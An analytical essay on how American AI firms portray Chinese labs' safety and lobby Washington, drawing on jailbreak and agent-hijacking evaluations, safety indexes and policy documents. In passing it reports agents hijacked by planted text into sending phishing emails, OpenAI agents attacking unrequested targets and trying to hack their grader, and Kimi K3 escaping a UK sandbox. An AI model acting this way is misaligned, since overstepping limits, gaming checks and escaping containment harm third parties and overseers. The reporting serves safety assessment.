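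The paper's best-known comparison comes from an evaluation CAISI published in September 2025, which tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested whether an attacker could plant text that diverted an AI agent from its user's task, for example by telling it to send phishing emails. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on the American models.

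CAISI assessed weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights. CAISI must have reached those models through services that OpenAI and Anthropic control, where the companies can add filters. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing a bare model with a finished product, though probably not all of it, since gpt-oss is open-weight.

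The evaluation also had a political purpose. A White House plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. The research group FAR.AI provided some in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), which reported that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time.

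Anthropic's last piece of evidence is an independent assessment, published in April 2026, of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic says the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "at a far higher rate than US frontier models", but gives no numbers. Refusal rates also don't show whether the model could give an attacker useful help, and failing to refuse matters less if it couldn't.

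Later tests of other Chinese models gave less uniform results. CAISI called the results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "mixed". The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and its safeguards let it help with cyberattacks, but it seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. TechInformed reported that in a joint British and American test, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test compared the models' abilities, and Kimi K3 was well behind. It failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

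Refusals offer limited protection in open-weight models because users can remove them. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, conclude that developers should set a lower threshold for concern before releasing weights than before offering a closed service.

### What Chinese regulators and labs do about safety

Anthropic concedes in its paper that "increasing numbers of researchers" in Chinese labs and policy circles worry about AI safety, but says this has not produced safety practices equal to American ones. Both claims are probably right, though the second needs qualifying.

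China's binding rules mostly address problems other than safety. Companies have been subject to an algorithm register since 2022, and Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's attention shifted in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Visitors to China's main AI conference that July saw less of a shift. They reported in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that regulators still cared mainly about information security and political content, and that labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that a revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements.

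The national risk framework, which is guidance rather than law, covers more of what worries Amodei. Its third edition, published in September 2026, addresses autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had credited an earlier edition with matching specific risks to technical countermeasures, but warned that the science of measuring AI safety was immature in China and everywhere else. Official views on urgency also differ. According to AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

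Much of the published Chinese testing has come from state-backed institutions. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, for which Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the results were much like those of Western labs, a more favorable account than he had given Congress. The same month a think tank under China's industry ministry tested 15 models from three Chinese companies and found high risks, but published most of the results without saying which model was which, as ChinAI reported. In February 2026 the think tank added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models when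 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied it.

The companies themselves have done less. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories of the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was "patchy". DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments. There were signs of change in autumn 2026, when the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* included a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi, a staged release for GLM-5.3, and work by DeepSeek on stopping agents from gaming their training rewards.

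The Future of Life Institute's index is the best side-by-side comparison. Seven experts, one based in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The "existential safety" column covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
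| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

Three American companies are clearly ahead of everyone else in the index. Among the rest, nationality predicts little about a company's score. Z.ai and Alibaba beat xAI overall, and both beat Meta on current harms. Companies earn points for disclosure, which hurts the three Chinese firms because none had published a safety framework and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

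The reviewers also wrote that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiative. State control and carelessness are therefore hard to treat as one problem, because the state is a main source of the safety practices these companies have. The reviewers criticized the companies for waiting for the state to act, which they called "complete passivity". Chip controls may be another constraint. Several people told the Asia Society that a shortage of computing power leaves Chinese labs with less of it for testing. Although they have an obvious interest in saying so, the claim is plausible because testing does require computing power.

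### "Carefully preventing"

In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that CCP-associated projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard quotes the passage in full. "CCP-associated" is vaguer than "state-controlled", and Amodei treats the association as if it determined how the projects would handle safety.

Alignment risks come from what an AI system itself might do. Cisco's test, the 94% figure and the Kimi K2.5 assessment are all about whether a person can get a model to help with harm. A model could refuse every such request and still deceive its developers. The existential safety grades are more relevant and give Amodei some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and all three Chinese companies failed. But a D+ is weak evidence of careful prevention, and Meta and xAI failed too.

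The same essay contains the best evidence against the sentence. Amodei describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He says similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, "including at Anthropic", and urges every frontier company to act as if what happened at OpenAI had happened to it. If American companies were already preventing these risks, they would have much less need for the extra year or two he asks for. Perhaps he meant that they are trying to prevent them and would do so if they had the time. That claim is more defensible, but it compares what American companies hope to do with what he expects Chinese companies to neglect.

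Chinese models can behave in similar ways. In August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in Britain by exploiting a configuration flaw, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The test was external, so it reveals little about Moonshot's own precautions. It is much harder to find out how often such incidents happen inside Chinese labs. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs, whereas most Chinese labs had not published even routine safety results by 2025. The lack of reported break-ins from those labs could mean that their agents are less capable, or that nobody has told the public.

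## Do these portrayals serve the companies that make them?

AI companies that warn Washington about China usually also want something from Washington. Critics charge that the companies benefit if officials believe them, and that this benefit shapes what they say about China more than the evidence does. It is easy to show that the companies benefit, but harder to show that this shapes what they say, because a true warning can benefit them too.

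The critics also disagree about what lab leaders really think. The harshest charge is that the leaders don't believe their own warnings. A milder one is motivated reasoning, meaning that they believe the warnings partly because it suits them, and so accept supporting evidence too easily. The belief may also be sincere and happen to benefit their companies. This is plausible, since someone who thinks AI will decide the balance of power has more reason than most people to start an AI company. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart when the belief starts to hurt the company, because a sincere believer will keep to it even then, unlike someone who never held it.

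A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it makes the speaker's word weaker evidence. If OpenAI would call DeepSeek dangerous whether or not it was, then its saying so is almost no evidence either way. Cisco's jailbreak test is different because anyone can download R1 and repeat it. Motive therefore matters most where the public has only the company's word, as with the bioweapons test on which Amodei said DeepSeek did worst.

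### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

Lehane's letter to the White House science office is a good test of whether portraying China this way serves OpenAI, because it contains both the company's warnings about China and its requests to the government. Lehane made five groups of proposals and cited China in support of each.

| Request | Argument from China | Gain for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Shield companies that join a voluntary federal programme from state laws on frontier models | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones | Fewer rules and less liability |
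| Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | No need to pay for much of its training data |
| Tax credits, loans, purchase guarantees and lighter environmental review for AI infrastructure | Otherwise the money will go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" | Cheaper data centres, built sooner |
| Faster security approval for AI tools in federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military | A very large customer |
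| Promote American AI abroad and keep Huawei chips and some Chinese models out of allied data centres | China will coerce poorer countries into using its AI | More customers and fewer competitors |

The argument about China is strongest on infrastructure, because China adds power capacity much faster than the US. Even on this point, Lehane gave no evidence that investors tired of waiting for American permits would fund Chinese projects.

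The argument is much weaker on copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". But without fair use, American companies would have to pay for some of their training data or do without it. Whether they would then lose the lead depends on the price, which he didn't discuss.

His argument against state laws is too broad, because it applies to any rule that binds American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, however good the rule is. A test that prevents a disaster in California is worth having even if Chinese labs skip it. OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory national rules, although China is no less of a rival than it was in 2025.

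Some of the requests, such as faster federal security approval, would make sense even if China had no AI industry. By OpenAI's figures, approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. Lehane suggested a faster route for companies that met certain criteria. These included being incorporated in the US and having a model of their own in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark, and OpenAI met both.

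*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's letter. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on why lobbyists mention China: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found the same national security framing in the responses of other big AI companies, including Google. The plan that the White House published that summer called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster permits and more government purchases of AI. However, the Trump administration already favoured deregulation, so the plan is weak evidence that the lobbying worked.

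The Internet Governance Project, a research group that had also opposed the TikTok ban, called OpenAI's approach "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it uses trade policy to increase state power. The group argued that OpenAI wanted to become a national champion, and that when OpenAI spoke of alignment with democratic values, it meant "using our product". The group's best point is that Lehane's definition of democratic AI starts with "a free market promoting free and fair competition", yet he asked the government to help keep Chinese competitors out of allied markets.

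The group overstated Lehane's request, though. It wrote that OpenAI wanted to ban Chinese models in all the countries in the top tier of the US export rules. Lehane had put the ban on a list of security requirements that "could" protect data centres in those countries. The ban covered Chinese equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks", which might mean all Chinese models or only the risky ones. The group also stated flatly that DeepSeek is not state-subsidised, with no more evidence than Lehane had offered for the opposite claim.

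### Altman's pitch in 2017

The best evidence of insincerity long predates the op-ed. From 2017 on, Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker investigation cited by Transformer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) When the officials asked for a source, Altman replied "I've heard things", as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

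China did publish a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed to lead the world by 2030, but aiming to lead in AI is different from running a crash programme to build AGI. The official is anonymous, and Altman may have believed a rumour. Even so, presenting a rumour as fact while asking for billions was careless at best.

The New Yorker also reported that in 2017 Greg Brockman considered playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a cofounder of Anthropic, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous not to. OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. The episode is hard to reconcile with a belief that authoritarian control of AI is the overriding danger, though Altman's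 op-ed came seven years later and OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds by then.

### China as an argument against regulation

Technology companies and their investors have often used China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have since launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

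*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to rivalry between countries, and that they linked unrestricted AI development to American values, a link several senators then repeated. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's regulations, which he said would seriously harm the public.

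One argument is that American rules would be a handicap because China has fewer, and another is that they would be harmful because China has rules. Different people made these arguments, and nobody contradicted himself. But if both strict and lax regulation in China count against regulation in America, the conclusion depends little on the facts about China. This is better evidence for the critics' charge than the fact that the companies profit.

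### Is China racing to build AGI?

Many of these arguments assume that China is racing the US to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has repeatedly challenged this assumption. In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, traces the history of the lobbying, and much of the Transformer investigation is based on it.

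The evidence comes mainly from Chinese policy documents. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to get AI into as many industries as possible and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

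The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to do it with. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

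Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it could make itself true. If Washington acts as though Beijing were racing, Beijing may decide that it has to. There are small signs of this effect. The White House's 2025 plan opens with the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

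Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, although one big enough to matter would need huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. More seriously, the argument refutes only some of the companies' claims. It contradicts what Altman told officials in 2017. But Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it counts the AI+ Initiative as a threat because China could gain an advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster. The secret police also do not need AGI to watch dissidents.

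Transformer discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two think tanks that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's chip policy. The article criticises the thinking behind that policy, so the funding is not a strong reason to distrust it.

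### Anthropic's stake in chips and distillation

Anthropic also stands to gain from the policies it asks for. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation would stop them from cheaply copying what its models can do.

Anthropic's position on distillation has hardened. In January 2025, Amodei took no position in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's paper described distillation as one of the two main ways Chinese labs stay competitive, along with getting hold of restricted chips. Anthropic said Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, which it called "systematic industrial espionage". It asked for legislation to clarify that such attacks are illegal, which suggests the law is unclear. In September 2026, China's Ministry of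 Commerce said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

The timing of the change fits two explanations. The change might reflect better evidence. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door" the labs depend on. The change might also reflect a bigger commercial threat, as Chinese models had improved in the meantime.

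Complaints about distillation are also hard to reconcile with the industry's position on copyright. The Internet Governance Project quoted a reader who found it ironic that OpenAI calls distillation a violation of its intellectual property after arguing that it could not avoid using other people's work to train its models. Using fraudulent accounts differs from reading public web pages because it involves deception, but the fraud would be just as wrong if a French company committed it. Anthropic's view that democracies need a lead over China, and that distillation shrinks that lead, makes distillation a matter of national security as well as a commercial dispute.

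In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, makes a similar charge about Amodei's September essay. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but describes the pacing plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf commented that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay". The NonZero Newsletter finds Amodei's views on China more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's.

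Pointing out that a proposal benefits the person who makes it is a weak objection if it would benefit everyone else too. Karpf's point about outside evaluators is stronger because it identifies something that could go wrong. The evaluators would work in Anthropic's offices, probably for far less than its engineers earn, and might hope to be hired. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and argues that such checks fail unless a government enforces them. The evaluators would depend on Anthropic's consent, whereas the existing chip controls on China, which Anthropic wants Washington to tighten, have the force of law.

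Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who said that Anthropic wanted to protect its competitive advantage from fast-improving Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company starts to look like "strategic infrastructure", and investors value it more highly.

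The newspaper has an obvious motive too, since Chinese companies would benefit if Washington relaxed its controls. So Xiao's claim has to be judged on the evidence, which is mixed. Anthropic says in its paper that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than the best closed ones, which suggests that the competition was not yet pressing. But in the same paper, Anthropic worries that cheap Chinese models could win over much of the developing world.

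### Nvidia profits from the opposite view

American companies that sell different things say different things about China, as we would expect if profit shaped what they say. Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". At an event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted the rest of the world to use American technology. The US government also had a financial stake, since it planned to take 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China.

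A company's business predicts its position fairly well, which partly supports the critics. But motive can't settle the dispute over chips, because Anthropic and Nvidia both profit from what they say and they can't both be right. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's argument because of his interests has to dismiss Nvidia's for the same reason, and would still have to judge the dispute by the evidence about chips.

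Defenders of the labs can also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have used the same threat to argue for different policies. In 2025 OpenAI used China to argue against state safety laws. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls, and has since asked for mandatory safety testing that would cover its own models. This counts against the idea that the companies are all making the same argument. It also shows that a warning about China can support more than one policy, so each company can choose the one that suits it.

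### Statements that cost the speaker something

A claim is more believable when making it hurts the speaker's interests. Few of the companies' statements about China pass this test, and some only seem to. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", playing down a threat that could have helped his case for chip controls. But DeepSeek's rise had just shaken the stock market, as NBC DFW reported, so the head of an American AI company also had good reason to sound reassuring. Altman's 2026 proposals for common standards with China would bind OpenAI, but the company gives up nothing until governments agree to them.

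The best example is from September 2025, when Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership to keep its technology from China's military and intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure an Anthropic executive gave the Financial Times. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported that the company expected some of the business to go to rivals.

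The true cost may have been smaller. The Financial Times later found that Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic said it was closing these accounts. The ban also protects Anthropic by making distillation harder. Still, giving up paying customers is stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay.

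Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance of Americans put its government business at risk, which is further evidence that the company's concern about repression is not only a way to attack foreign competitors.

Both examples are about how governments might use AI. No lab leader has suffered a comparable loss for claiming that Chinese companies neglect safety. The closest to a statement against interest on that subject is Clark's favourable account of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety results, which came a month after his testimony to Congress.
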